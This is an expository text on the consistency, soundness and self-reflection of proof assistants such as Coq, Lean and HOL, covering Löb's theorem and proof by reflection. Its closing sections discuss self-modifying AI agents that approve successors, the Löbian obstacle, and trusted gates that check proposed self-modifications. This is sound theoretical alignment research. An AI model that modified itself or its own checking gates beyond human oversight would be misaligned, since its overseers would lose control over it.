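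Barras proved that the Calculus of Constructions with universes is consistent relative to IZF, a constructive set theory, extended with a number of inaccessible cardinals. He formalised the argument in Coq, using a description of IZF in type theory. Sozeau refers to a more recent proof that he and Amin Timany worked out for a system closer to Coq's, with inductive types, universe polymorphism and cumulativity. But in their calculus, equality is a judgement with its own rules and declarations of data types have no parameters, so a reader still has to connect that calculus to PCUIC.

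Carneiro interpreted Lean's types as sets and its universes as inaccessible stages of the cumulative hierarchy. He showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC with countably many inaccessible cardinals is. A much weaker assumption would not suffice, because for each n one can construct, inside Lean, a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Benzmüller and Kirchner add that Lean has no counterpart to HOL without infinity, since Lean's lowest universe contains the natural numbers.

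The meta-theory can also be a type theory. By Gödel's theorem, it then needs at least one more universe than the object theory, and proofs such as the one by Adjedj and colleagues tend to use a few more than that. Type theorists commonly guess that a small fixed number of extra universes is enough, however many the object theory has.

### How circular are these proofs?

Critics of consistency proofs usually complain that they presuppose what they prove. If a theory S proves that a weaker theory T is consistent, anyone who doubts T has at least as much reason to doubt S.

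If S proves Con(T) and S is consistent, then T is consistent too. Suppose T were inconsistent. Then some derivation in T would end in a contradiction. That derivation can be checked step by step in S, so S would also prove ¬Con(T) and be inconsistent. But when S contains all the axioms and rules of T, the implication from S's consistency to T's is obvious without a proof of Con(T), since any contradiction in T is already a contradiction in S. HOL + I contains HOL, so the complaint is right about Harrison's second result, which gives someone who doubts HOL no reason to believe in it.

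Harrison concedes that one can consider his results pointless, and he defends them mainly as a protection against bugs. It would be odd for a bug that nobody had met elsewhere to appear in just this proof. A tool by Steven Obua can also export HOL Light's proofs to Isabelle/HOL, whose kernel works quite differently. These are good answers to doubts about the program but not to doubts about the logic, because the two systems implement similar logics and would share an inconsistency.

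The complaint is weaker the less alike S and T are. Lean has inductive types, a universe of propositions that may quantify over all propositions, and a rule that any two proofs of a proposition are equal. ZFC has none of these as primitives. Someone who accepts set theory isn't thereby committed to accepting this combination, so they learn something new from Carneiro's proof. Similarly, as Constable recounts, Abhishek Anand and Vincent Rahli defined a meaning in Coq for the types of the proof assistant Nuprl and proved over a hundred of Nuprl's rules valid, which reduced Nuprl's consistency to Coq's.

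The consistency proof for New Foundations, a set theory that Quine proposed in 1937, is perhaps the clearest example of one that isn't circular. New Foundations has a set of all sets, which ZFC excludes, and for decades nobody knew whether it was consistent. *New Foundations is consistent* (Wilshaw, 2024) presents a version of Randall Holmes's proof that the theory is consistent relative to ZFC, which Wilshaw formalised in Lean. Mathematicians were already confident in ZFC, but that had not settled whether New Foundations was consistent.

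Wilshaw also wrote the argument out for human readers, which matters because Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC. In a message quoted by Constable, Paulson calls it "perverse" to demand that proof assistants be verified and then trust them to verify themselves. He wants proofs that humans can read, and a reader can check such a consistency proof without relying on any of the systems involved. HOL's designers can't avoid the stronger theory this way, but they can at least state clearly what it adds.

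### Artemov's scheme

The logician Sergei Artemov questions the formula that Gödel's theorem is about. Write Prf(x, ⊥) for "x encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic" (PA). The usual statement of consistency is

∀x ¬Prf(x, ⊥).

If PA is consistent, it can't prove this. But Artemov argues that consistency, as Hilbert understood it, concerns actual derivations, each of which is a finite text. He would therefore express consistency as a scheme, with one sentence ¬Prf(n, ⊥) for each number n. On his account, proving a scheme means giving a procedure that produces a proof of each instance, along with a proof in PA that the procedure always works.

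His procedure finds the most complex formula in a derivation D. By a theorem of Tarski, PA can't define truth for all arithmetical formulas, but it can define truth for all formulas up to any fixed complexity. The procedure picks a definition that covers every formula in D and proves in PA, line by line, that each line is true. A contradiction isn't true, so D doesn't end in one. PA can also prove that, for every x, some PA proof establishes ¬Prf(x, ⊥). Similarly, in Coq one might prove normalization for any fixed number of universes but not for all of them at once.

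Critics can object that "PA proves of each derivation that it is harmless" is a weaker claim than "every derivation is harmless". The second follows from the first only if we assume that what PA proves about individual derivations is true, and someone who doubts PA won't grant that.

A further difficulty is that a much simpler procedure meets the same formal condition. Given a derivation D, it checks whether D ends in a contradiction. If D doesn't, the check itself yields a proof of ¬Prf(n, ⊥), where n encodes D. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including ¬Prf(n, ⊥). PA can verify that one of the two must happen. This gives no support to PA, because the same argument works just as well for an inconsistent theory. A defender of Artemov can reply that his own procedure does more, since it explains why each derivation does not end in a contradiction. That is true, but then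 the explanation through truth definitions supplies the evidence, and the provability of the scheme adds little.

Artemov's point about the formula is still useful. PA's failure to prove Con(PA) is no evidence against PA, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent PA from proving, for any derivation someone writes down, that it doesn't end in a contradiction. This changes little in practice for users of Coq or Lean, who need to know about derivations that nobody has written yet.

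### Martin-Löf's type of all types

In 1971, Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a single type V of all types, which was a member of itself:

V : V.

He also gave a proof that the theory was normalizing, which would have made it consistent. Jean-Yves Girard then showed that it was inconsistent. (The paradox due to Hurkens is a shorter version of Girard's.)

The two results can't both be right, so any proof of normalization for this theory must contain a mistake or rely on inconsistent principles. The usual explanation is that each of Martin-Löf's steps was valid, but he reasoned in an informal theory that itself had a type of all types.

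The method shows how this can happen. A normalization proof like Barras and Werner's assigns to each type T a set ⟦T⟧ of well-behaved terms. Interpreting V requires collecting the possible interpretations of all types, including V itself. Someone who accepts a type of all types will see no problem with such a collection in the meta-theory. In set theory, the construction fails because the collection would have to be one of the things it is built from.

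Machine-checking would not have prevented this error, because a correct kernel for a proof assistant with V : V would have accepted a formalised version of Martin-Löf's proof. Everyday experience might not have helped either, because Girard's contradiction requires a contrived construction far from ordinary mathematics. An attempt to build a model in a theory with different foundations would have exposed the problem. This is the strongest reason to value the set-theoretic models of Barras, Timany and Sozeau, and Carneiro, even though they rest on large assumptions. If Coq's or Lean's rules contained a mistake like V : V, the person constructing the model would have failed to find a set to interpret the universe.

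### A consistent theory can prove falsehoods

Even if the case for consistency succeeds, the theory may still be unsound. One consistent but unsound theory is T, which is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom ∃x Prf(x, ⊥), which states that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

T proves that some number encodes a proof of ⊥. For each particular number n, it also proves ¬Prf(n, ⊥), since this only requires checking whether n encodes such a proof. These theorems don't lead to a contradiction, because a derivation is finite and can use only finitely many of the facts about particular numbers. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. Gödel's original proof of his first incompleteness theorem assumed that the theory was not ω-inconsistent, but later versions assume only that it is consistent.

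Suppose a program tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops when it finds a number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. T proves that the program stops, but if PA is consistent, the program runs forever. A user may see no other sign of a problem, because T also proves every theorem of PA. A proof assistant for T could have a correct and complete checker, run on flawless hardware, and still certify that this program stops.

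Consistency alone is enough to guarantee that a proved statement is true if it is a $\Pi_1$ statement, which has the form "this never happens" for an event that a machine can recognise. It isn't enough for statements of the form "this eventually happens", because when such a statement is false, there is no single moment at which it is refuted.

| Claim | Does consistency guarantee it? |
|---|---|
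| The program never writes outside its own memory | Yes |
| The program answers this request within 1,000 steps | Yes |
| The program eventually answers this request | No |
| The program eventually answers every request | No |
| No derivation in theory A ends in a contradiction | Yes |
| Every well-typed term of theory A reaches a final form | No |

The second row shows a way around the problem, which is to add a limit. If the promise is that a program will answer within 1,000 steps, rather than just eventually, one can check it by running the program for that many steps.

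Consistency is enough for some famous problems in mathematics but not for others. Fermat's Last Theorem and Goldbach's conjecture each state that no counterexample exists, and a machine could recognise a counterexample to either. Mathematicians have shown that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this form. For the 17-million-line Lean proof that Alpöge announced, the consistency of Lean's logic is therefore enough at this layer. The twin prime conjecture states that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2, and no computation could refute this. Accepting a Lean proof of it would mean relying on Lean for more than consistency.

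A consistent but unsound meta-theory could also prove a false theorem about a checker, such as "if the checker answers yes, a derivation exists", because the theorem claims that something exists. Before erasure, MetaCoq's checker returns the derivation along with the answer, so the theorem can be restated as "the checker never returns yes with an invalid derivation", for which consistency is enough. The extracted program no longer returns the derivation, so the restated theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

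People who ask about soundness often get an answer about consistency. In a discussion among Lean users, Ozdemir (2023) asked whether Lean is sound, meaning that every provable theorem is true. Carneiro replied that it is, because it is consistent relative to ZFC with countably many inaccessible cardinals. Relative consistency alone does not establish soundness, since T is also consistent relative to a theory that nearly everyone accepts. But Carneiro's proof supports a stronger answer. It interprets Lean's natural numbers as those of set theory, so every arithmetical theorem of Lean is also a theorem of ZFC with those cardinals. If that theory's axioms are true, so are Lean's theorems about numbers, including those about what eventually happens.

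This requires the reader to believe that the axioms are true, not just consistent. ZFC could in principle be consistent and still wrong about whether some program stops, so a proof of its consistency would not rule out such an error. Hardly any mathematicians expect one, because they think of the axioms as describing sets and not merely as rules that have not yet led to a contradiction.

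## Ask whether "provable" may be turned into "true" inside the system

Suppose MetaCoq's checker accepts a syntax tree t as a proof of ⌜A⌝, the syntax tree that represents the statement A. The correctness theorem then lets a user conclude inside Coq that t has type ⌜A⌝ under the rules of PCUIC. This proves □A, the statement that ⌜A⌝ is provable, but not A itself. If A is 2 + 2 = 4, A is about numbers, whereas □A is about syntax trees and the MetaCoq team's rules for them. To get from □A to A, the user needs the reflection principle, □A → A. No checker-correctness theorem supplies this principle, because such a theorem shows only that a program follows the rules, not that the statements derived from the rules are true.

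By Löb's theorem, Coq can prove an instance of the principle only if it can already prove A. The proof is worth going through in full because each of the several legitimate ways to get from □A to A avoids some step or assumption in it.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, states them for any theory T that contains a little arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise:

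- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because anyone who has a proof of A can encode it, and T can check the encoding. D2 holds because combining a proof of A → B with a proof of A and adding one more step gives a proof of B. D3 is D1 carried out inside T, and it takes by far the most work to prove. Paulson derives it from a more general lemma, that T proves α → □α for every $\Sigma_1$ sentence α. His proof of the lemma needs long deductions in the formal calculus.

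The proof also needs a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to □L → A. Roughly, L states "if this sentence is provable, then A". Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb’s Theorem*, compare such sentences to a program that prints its own source code. The program contains a template of itself with a hole in it, and fills the hole with a quoted copy of the template. In logic, the template is a formula with a variable x:

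F(x) = "if the formula with code x, applied to x, is provable, then A".

Let f be the code of F, and let L be F(f). Then L states that A holds if the formula with code f, applied to f, is provable. The formula with code f is F, and F applied to f is L.

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following:

1. L → (□L → A), by the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), by D1 and line 1.
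3. □L → □(□L → A), by D2 and line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), by D2 and line 3.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → A, from line 6 and the assumption □A → A.
8. L, from line 7, since L is equivalent to □L → A.
9. □L, by D1 and line 8.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

Line 7 uses the assumption. Line 9 depends on it indirectly, because D1 applies only if the whole proof of L, including the proof of □A → A, is a proof in T.

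Löb's theorem requires a proof of □A → A. It is not enough for □A → A to be true. If T is consistent, then □⊥ is false, so □⊥ → ⊥ is true, but ⊥ does not follow. The implication (□A → A) → A, which some authors use as shorthand for the theorem, is therefore wrong if read literally.

If we replace "provable" with "true" in L, the argument can prove any statement. For example, L could become "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If that sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. But this is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument can't be carried out in T because, by Tarski's theorem, T can't define truth for its own sentences. Harrison mentions that Löb's theorem is older than the informal paradox, which a referee of Löb's paper suggested. In *Löb's Theorem*, Bailitis (2024) checked a proof of the theorem in Isabelle, using Paulson's definition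 of provability.

### Three instances of the principle

If T proves A, then it trivially proves □A → A. For example, T proves 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", because an implication follows from its conclusion. Nobody needs this instance, since they can use A directly.

Let A be 2 + 2 = 5, which T refutes. If T could also prove □A → A, it could prove ¬□A, meaning that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof in T. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so ¬□A implies that T is consistent, which a consistent T can't prove. A consistent T therefore can't prove ¬□A or □A → A, even though it proves that 2 + 2 is not 5.

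Let G be Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Proving the instance □G → G in T is as hard as proving G there, even though the instance seems to concern only the reliability of T, because the ten lines above would turn any proof of it into a proof of G. If T can neither prove nor refute G, then T can't prove □G → G either, even if G is true.

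If we add the axiom that T is consistent, the extended theory proves □G → G. This is because a consistent theory of this kind proves no false $\Pi_1$ sentence, and Paulson's lemma lets us formalize the argument for this in T, for G or any other $\Pi_1$ sentence. However, □ still means provability in T without the new axiom. If we read it as provability in the extended theory, Löb's theorem applies again. The argument also doesn't cover the twin prime conjecture, which isn't a $\Pi_1$ sentence.

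### An interpreter for Coq in Coq

In type theory, a proof of □A → A is a function that takes the syntax tree of any proof of A and returns a proof of A. Programmers would call this an interpreter or a denotation function. If someone wrote such a function in Coq that worked for every statement, it would also work for False, giving a function of type □False → False. Gross, Erbsen and colleagues point out in *A Performant Prototype Rewriting Primitive for Coq* (2023) that any total denotation function therefore yields a proof of False.

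Löb's proof turns into a short program that makes this concrete. Choose L so that a member of L is the same thing as a function from □L to False, and define

loop : □L → False,
loop s = run (app s (quote s)).

Here s is the syntax tree of a program of type L. The function `quote` produces a tree that represents s itself, and `app` builds the tree for applying one program to another. So `app s (quote s)` represents the program s applied to its own source code. The result would have type False, and `run` evaluates it. Since `loop` is itself a program of type L, it has a syntax tree ⌜loop⌝, and

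loop ⌜loop⌝

is a proof of False. Each ingredient corresponds to part of Löb's proof: `app` to D2, `quote` to D3, the existence of ⌜loop⌝ to D1, and `run` to the assumption.

If we evaluate this term, `loop` calls `run` on the tree that represents `loop ⌜loop⌝`. To evaluate the tree, `run` has to evaluate `loop ⌜loop⌝`, which calls `run` on the same tree again, and so on forever. Python allows infinite loops like this one, and an interpreter for Python can be written in Python. But Coq accepts only functions that always return an answer. Since `app` and `quote` only build trees, `run` must be the function that can't exist.

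Not every language whose programs all terminate is subject to this argument. Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg built a self-interpreter for one such language, Fω. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein discussed it with Brown and found that its syntax trees have no separate representation for types. They use the surrounding language's types instead, so there is no way to construct the type L that the argument needs. MetaCoq represents types as syntax trees too, so this exception doesn't apply to Coq.

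### Replaying a derivation and unquoting a term

Löb's theorem rules out a single function that handles every derivation, but a user can still turn a given derivation into a proof. If MetaCoq's checker accepts t, the user can give the term that t represents to Coq's kernel. If the kernel also accepts it, the user has a proof of A without needing □A → A as a general principle. This should work for every derivation, provided that the kernel accepts what PCUIC allows. Coq can't turn that observation into a proof of □A → A, however, because the kernel checks each term separately.

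MetaCoq automates the process. Sozeau describes an OCaml plugin that can quote a Coq term, turning it into a syntax tree, and unquote a tree, turning it back into a term. A program written in Coq can compute a syntax tree and have the plugin add it as a new definition. The plugin translates the tree into the kernel's own format, and the kernel checks the result like any other definition. Unquoting is a command to the proof assistant that can fail, not a function of type □A → A, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it.

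Sozeau gives the example of parametricity, which derives from a type a predicate that all its members should satisfy. For the type of functions that take any type X and a member of X and return a member of X, the predicate implies that the function returns its argument unchanged. According to Sozeau, one can show that a procedure builds a proof of the predicate for any well-typed term. But "builds a proof" here means "builds a syntax tree with the right type", so the theorem has the form □A. To learn something about an actual function, the user runs the procedure on that function and unquotes the result, which requires a second check by the kernel every time.

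A user may have a proof of □A without having written down a derivation of A. In Coq, the user can often evaluate the proof to get a derivation and then replay it, because a proof that something exists computes to an actual example if it uses no axioms. This relies on normalization, and it can fail for results that depend on MetaCoq's normalization axiom, because evaluation can get stuck on an axiom. A consistent classical theory may prove □A even though no derivation of A exists.

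### Proof by reflection

Replaying requires the whole proof, which may be very long. Sometimes a user can avoid building it by proving that a fast test is reliable. Harrison gives the example of a logic, studied by Stanisław Leśniewski, whose only connective is ↔. A formula is provable in it exactly when every variable occurs an even number of times.

To use this fact in Coq, one first defines a data type of formulas, whose members are variables and expressions f ↔ g. A function ⟦f⟧ then computes the truth value of f from the truth values of its variables, and another function, `even`, counts how often each variable occurs. The theorem to prove is

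if even f = true, then ⟦f⟧ = true, whatever the values of the variables.

The proof is easy if we write true as 0 and false as 1. Then p ↔ q has the value p + q, except that 1 + 1 counts as 0. So the value of a formula is the sum of its variables, and a variable that occurs an even number of times contributes nothing.

Suppose a user wants to prove (p ↔ (q ↔ r)) ↔ ((r ↔ p) ↔ q), where p, q and r are Booleans. A tactic constructs the corresponding f. The kernel computes `even f`, gets true, and applies the theorem to conclude that ⟦f⟧ = true. Since ⟦f⟧ computes to the user's original expression, the kernel accepts this as a proof of the original statement by conversion. The proof object contains f and one use of the theorem, but not the many small steps needed to rearrange one side into the other.

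This technique does turn a successful check into truth, but only for a fragment of the logic. Formulas built from variables and ↔ can't refer to provability, so the fragment contains no sentence like L and Löb's argument doesn't apply. Robert Boyer and J Moore used a similar function, called MEANING, in their prover NQTHM. Harrison quotes their remark that there is "nothing magic or 'meta'" about it. By Tarski's theorem, no such function can cover every statement of the logic in which it is defined.

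Gross and colleagues apply the technique to something much larger. Their rewriter simplifies expressions for Fiat Cryptography, a project that generates verified arithmetic code for all the major web browsers. For every syntax tree E in a fairly simple typed language, they proved

⟦Rewrite(E)⟧ = ⟦E⟧.

Given an expression e, their tactic finds a tree E with ⟦E⟧ = e, has the kernel compute Rewrite(E), and translates the result back into an ordinary expression. They estimated that one of Coq's standard rewriting tactics, which produces a proof of every step, would take over a thousand times the age of the universe on the largest example they needed. Their tool generates code for the largest of the usual curves in under four minutes. But the simple typed language leaves out most dependent types, so the rewriter can't handle arbitrary Coq terms.

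### Reflecting a weaker theory in a stronger one

To extend the rewriter to all of Coq, Gross and colleagues suggest using MetaCoq's syntax trees. This would require a denotation function for everything Coq can express, which Löb's theorem rules out, so they propose limiting the number of universes. A denotation function for terms that use at most n universes could exist in Coq if the function itself can use a few more, and a tactic could generate a suitable version for each goal.

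Let □ₙA mean that A has a proof with at most n universes. The stronger theory could prove □ₙA → A, and the first eight lines of Löb's argument would still hold with □ₙ in place of □. But the proof of L in line 8 uses □ₙA → A, whose proof needs more than n universes. The argument fails at line 9, which requires a proof of L with at most n universes, because the earlier lines don't provide one.

Set theory has a version of this that doesn't need any new axioms. Harrison explains that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, proves

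□ₙA → A,

where □ₙA now means that A follows from the first n axioms of ZF, in some fixed order. The proof uses a theorem of set theory, also called a reflection theorem, by which any single statement that holds of all sets also holds in some particular stage of the set-theoretic hierarchy. Suppose A is false. Then "the first n axioms hold and A doesn't" is true of all sets, so it is true in some stage of the hierarchy. That stage is a model of the first n axioms in which A fails, so A doesn't follow from them.

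Any proof in ZF uses finitely many axioms, so one of these theorems covers it. This doesn't let ZF prove □A → A, because ZF proves a separate theorem for each n and can't combine them into one statement about all n. For the same reason, a tactic can handle any given number of universes, even though no single function can handle every number of them.

Gross and colleagues describe another obstacle besides Löb's theorem. It involves the semisimplicial types, a sequence in which each type depends on the earlier ones in an increasingly complicated way. One can write a function that takes n and returns the syntax tree of the nth type, and one can prove that all these trees are well-typed. They all need just one universe. But nobody knows whether one can write a function that returns the types themselves. A general denotation function would immediately provide such a function, so writing it is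 at least as hard as solving this open problem. Here, too, Gross and colleagues would have a tactic generate what each goal needs.

### Adding a reflection rule to a kernel

A developer could also build reflection into the kernel as a new rule:

from □A, infer A.

The rule is weaker than the reflection principle □A → A, because a user can apply the rule only after proving □A, whereas the principle can also be used when □A is an assumption. Harrison shows that the rule adds no new theorems if T is 1-consistent, meaning that every $\Sigma_1$ sentence it proves is true. Since □A is $\Sigma_1$, a 1-consistent theory proves it only if a proof of A exists. Consistency alone is not enough, because Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is a consistent theory that proves □⊥, and the rule would make it inconsistent.

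Even for a 1-consistent theory, T can't prove that the rule is harmless. The new kernel accepts proofs that use the rule, so one might want □ to count these as proofs too. Then any proof of □A would extend to a proof of A by one more step, and T could prove

□□A → □A.

The rule that infers A from □A is a reflection principle. If □ covered proofs that use this rule, then by Löb's theorem T would prove □A for every A, including ⊥, and the rule would then give ⊥. The definition of □ must therefore exclude the rule. Developers of Nuprl proposed two ways to handle this restriction. One is an infinite sequence of logics, where the rule passes from provability at one level to the logic at the level below. The other is a single logic in which every use of the rule carries a number, and any use inside an encoded proof must carry a smaller one. This decrease also causes trouble for agents that approve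 successors.

Such a rule saves time. Suppose a user proves D(⌜A⌝) → □A for some fast test D. The kernel can then run D and, if D accepts A, add A to its theorems without a detailed proof. Milawa switches from one of its checkers to the next in a similar way.

Harrison doubted in 1995 that the gain was worth the trouble. He compared reflection with the LCF approach, where even a user's own proof procedures must go through the kernel's basic rules. As a deliberately difficult test, he implemented binary decision diagrams, a method for handling Boolean formulas, in the LCF style. The result ran about 40 times slower than a direct implementation, which he considered significant but not outrageous. He accepted that some theorems need absurdly long proofs, since Gödel's methods produce examples, but he knew of no natural theorem with this problem.

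He also listed several drawbacks. The fastest algorithms rely on arrays and shared data structures, which make correctness proofs much harder. The developer has to add code to a running system, and the theorem is usually about a function in the logic, not the program that runs. For instance, when NQTHM's users proved a simplifier correct, the system installed compiled Lisp code for it. Integers in that Lisp silently wrapped around when they grew too large, unlike the integers in the proof, so Boyer and Moore had to add precautions by hand. It is also difficult to make a reflective kernel produce a detailed proof that an independent checker could verify. In a mailing list message, *Re: Paper on reflection* (1995), Harrison added that reflection usually makes the implementation part of the description of the logic, whereas an LCF system's logic can be described simply, without reference to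 the program.

Gross and colleagues' experience is evidence against Harrison's view that step-by-step proofs are nearly always fast enough. Their slowdown, from minutes to longer than the age of the universe, is not a constant factor. However, they trace it to how Coq handles bound variables and large proof terms, and they think a system without dependent types, such as Isabelle/HOL, could avoid much of it. Harrison was writing mainly about HOL, so his view may still hold there.

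Coq also gets the speed without adding a reflection rule. Its kernel already evaluates programs when it tests conversion, and the theorem about `Rewrite` is an ordinary theorem that the kernel has checked. Most of Harrison's objections to a new rule therefore don't apply. But these computations are practical only with the kernel's fast evaluators, which MetaCoq's theorem doesn't cover.

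## Match the layers to an agent that relies on its own proofs

Someone who has a derivation of A can replay it, so they don't need □A → A. They can't do this if the proof doesn't exist yet. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe an agent that acts only on proofs and must decide whether to approve a successor that will do the same. They call a design "tiling" if it can approve copies of itself, so that the design repeats from one generation to the next.

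### The inference the agent needs

Suppose an agent A controls the gates of a dam. Its goal G is that the water never rises above the top of the dam. A reasons in a theory T, which contains arithmetic and a description of the dam and the river. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action leads to G. A could hand control to a faster successor B, which also acts only on proofs in T. Handing over control is an action, so A must first prove in T that doing so leads to G.

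Write b for the statement that B performs a certain action. A's proof would go as follows:

1. If b, then B's checker has accepted some text p as a proof of b → G.
2. If the checker has accepted p, then p is a proof of b → G in T, so □(b → G).
3. If □(b → G), then b → G.
4. Therefore, if b, then G.

A can get line 1 by reading B's source code. Line 2 is checker correctness. Line 3 is the reflection principle, which takes the argument from "the successor proved it" to "it is so". By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for an action only if T already proves that the action leads to G. A could therefore establish line 3 for everything B might do only if T proved that all of it was safe, including keeping the gates shut during a flood. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. It arises even if B is an exact copy of A.

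Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the same problem in terms of expected utility in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). Their agent has a default action and an untrusted "suggester", which may propose another action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof passes the check, and otherwise takes the default. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this design does at least as well as the default. But an agent that reasons in T can't use the same argument to justify a successor with the same design. If T proved the instances of reflection that the argument needs, it would also prove that every available action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default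 the worst choice.

A needs a general statement about B, such as line 3, because it can't work out B's actions in advance and check them one by one. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Fallenstein and Soares's reason for this, which they call the Vingean principle. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

### What the layers mean for the agent

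If T is a logic like Coq's, each layer beneath a checked proof corresponds to something that A must rely on when it approves B.

| Layer | What A relies on | Can A prove it in T? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and compiler | B's hardware runs the code that A examined | Only for a formal model of the hardware |
| Checker correctness | B accepts only proofs that follow T's rules | Yes |
| Computation rules | B's results don't depend on the order of evaluation, and terms keep their types | Mostly |
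| Normalization | B's checker finishes on every valid proof | No, if T is consistent |
| Consistency | B never proves that something won't happen when it will | No, if T is consistent |
| Soundness | Whatever B proves is true | No, if T is consistent |

MetaCoq's theorem is about the second row. An agent with such a theorem could establish line 2 of its argument, subject to the theorem's assumptions, but it would still lack line 3.

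Fallenstein and Soares's model explicitly includes the hardware. They assign a separate probability and expected utility to the case where the successor's next move no longer comes from running its program on an observation. An agent can thus allow for a broken machine even if it can't prove that the machine won't break.

Termination matters less for the agent than its place among the layers suggests. B can stop checking after a minute and take the default action. If A has confirmed that the default is safe, a checker that runs too long makes B miss an opportunity but doesn't endanger the dam. A time limit doesn't protect against a false theorem, because B would act on the theorem before the limit expired.

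### "Never" and "eventually"

A's goal that the water never rises above the top is a $\Pi_1$ statement if a computer can simulate the dam. T's consistency is then enough for line 3, since a consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves no false $\Pi_1$ statement. This makes A's task easier but doesn't remove the obstacle, because A can't prove T's consistency in T.

Other goals need more, and for them the obstacle is useful. Suppose the goal is that someone eventually presses a certain button. At each step the agent can press it or wait. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it anyway. Both cases meet the goal, so it waits. The agent is in the same position at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. No single step exposes the mistake, because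 the goal has no deadline.

A theory that proved its own reflection principle would justify this reasoning, but by Löb's theorem it would also be inconsistent. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button if that is its default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they require that any solution to the obstacle not bring the paradox back. They doubt that formal proof is the cause, because a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues ran into almost the same paradox.

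A deadline, such as step 100, removes the difficulty, because consistency is then enough again.

Discounting extends this to goals with no deadline. Suppose a plan earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The claim that plan a earns at least as much in total as the default plan d compares two infinite sums, but if it is false, a finite number of steps will refute it. Suppose a has earned 0.5 after three steps. The remaining weights add up to 1/8, so a can't finish above 0.625. If d has already earned 0.7, the claim is false. The claim is therefore equivalent to the $\Pi_1$ statement that d's earnings so far never exceed a's earnings so far plus everything a could still earn. Fallenstein and Soares use this equivalence to handle discounted reward with theories that guarantee only $\Pi_1$ statements, as long as the rewards and weights are computable.

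### Why a correct checker isn't enough

One can object that the obstacle comes from holding B to a standard that A doesn't meet itself. A acts once it has proved b → G, without first proving that T is sound, and mathematicians treat set theory the same way. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who found it, so B's proofs are as good as A's if B follows the same rules. A only needs to establish that B follows them, and T can prove that. On this view, self-trust belongs to the implementation layer, and a reasoner that verifies its own checker has all the self-trust it needs or could reasonably ask for.

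The LessWrong essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* also argues that the obstacle isn't a genuine problem. It gives the agent a belief about its logic without adding that belief to the logic's axioms. A commenter replies that the proofs in the 2013 paper still seem to hold, and asks how the belief affects the rest of the agent's reasoning. This is a serious difficulty because if the belief lets A use line 3, A is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory than B, and if it doesn't, A still can't approve B.

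The objection is right about A's own actions. When A has a proof of b → G, it needs no principle connecting provability with truth, because the proof already ends in b → G. But to approve B, A has to cover proofs that nobody has found yet, for actions that nobody has chosen yet, so it has no derivation to replay. It can't use the rule "from □A, infer A" either, because that rule requires a proof of □(b → G), and A knows only that B will have such a proof if B acts. A needs an implication from provability to truth that covers every case, and Löb's theorem prevents A from proving one.

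The same problem appears in *A simple model of the Loebstacle*, where every agent in a sequence uses Peano arithmetic. Each agent can continue, quit or explode, and it searches for proofs of high utility before proofs of low utility. To show that the next agent won't explode, an agent may have to show that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove some false claim about how good exploding is. This would amount to proving Peano arithmetic consistent. Sharing a theory and following its rules correctly therefore isn't enough to let each agent prove that the next one won't explode.

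### Checking each proof on arrival

A could make B submit a proof with each action, instead of approving B's future actions in advance. A would let B act only after checking the proof. A could then replay every proof, so it would not need line 3.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes this arrangement for programs that modify themselves. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change and supplies evidence for it, and a small trusted "gate" checks the evidence. In her example, the program is an interpreter that can change its own rule for applying functions, and the gate requires a Lean proof that the change leaves existing behaviour intact. One accepted change defines what it means to apply a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because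 the required proof does not exist. Amin argues that language models make the method practical because they can write the proofs without needing to be trusted.

Amin also lets the system change the gates. The interpreter has several levels, and a change to the gate at one level must pass the gate at the level above. If there are finitely many levels, the top gate must either stay as it is or depend on someone outside the system, because no gate approves changes to itself.

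*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a simpler version for an operating system that can replace itself. Each update must come with a proof that it behaves safely until the next replacement. The system also compares the update's replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, with the old one and rejects the update if they differ. The designers then have to establish only once that the checker is correct and that what it accepts is true. However, later versions can never improve the mechanism or the logic it uses.

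Checking on arrival isn't always possible. A may have been switched off to make room for B. During a flood, B may have to act before A could finish checking. B may also use a theory that A's checker doesn't handle, perhaps because B was built to use a better theory.

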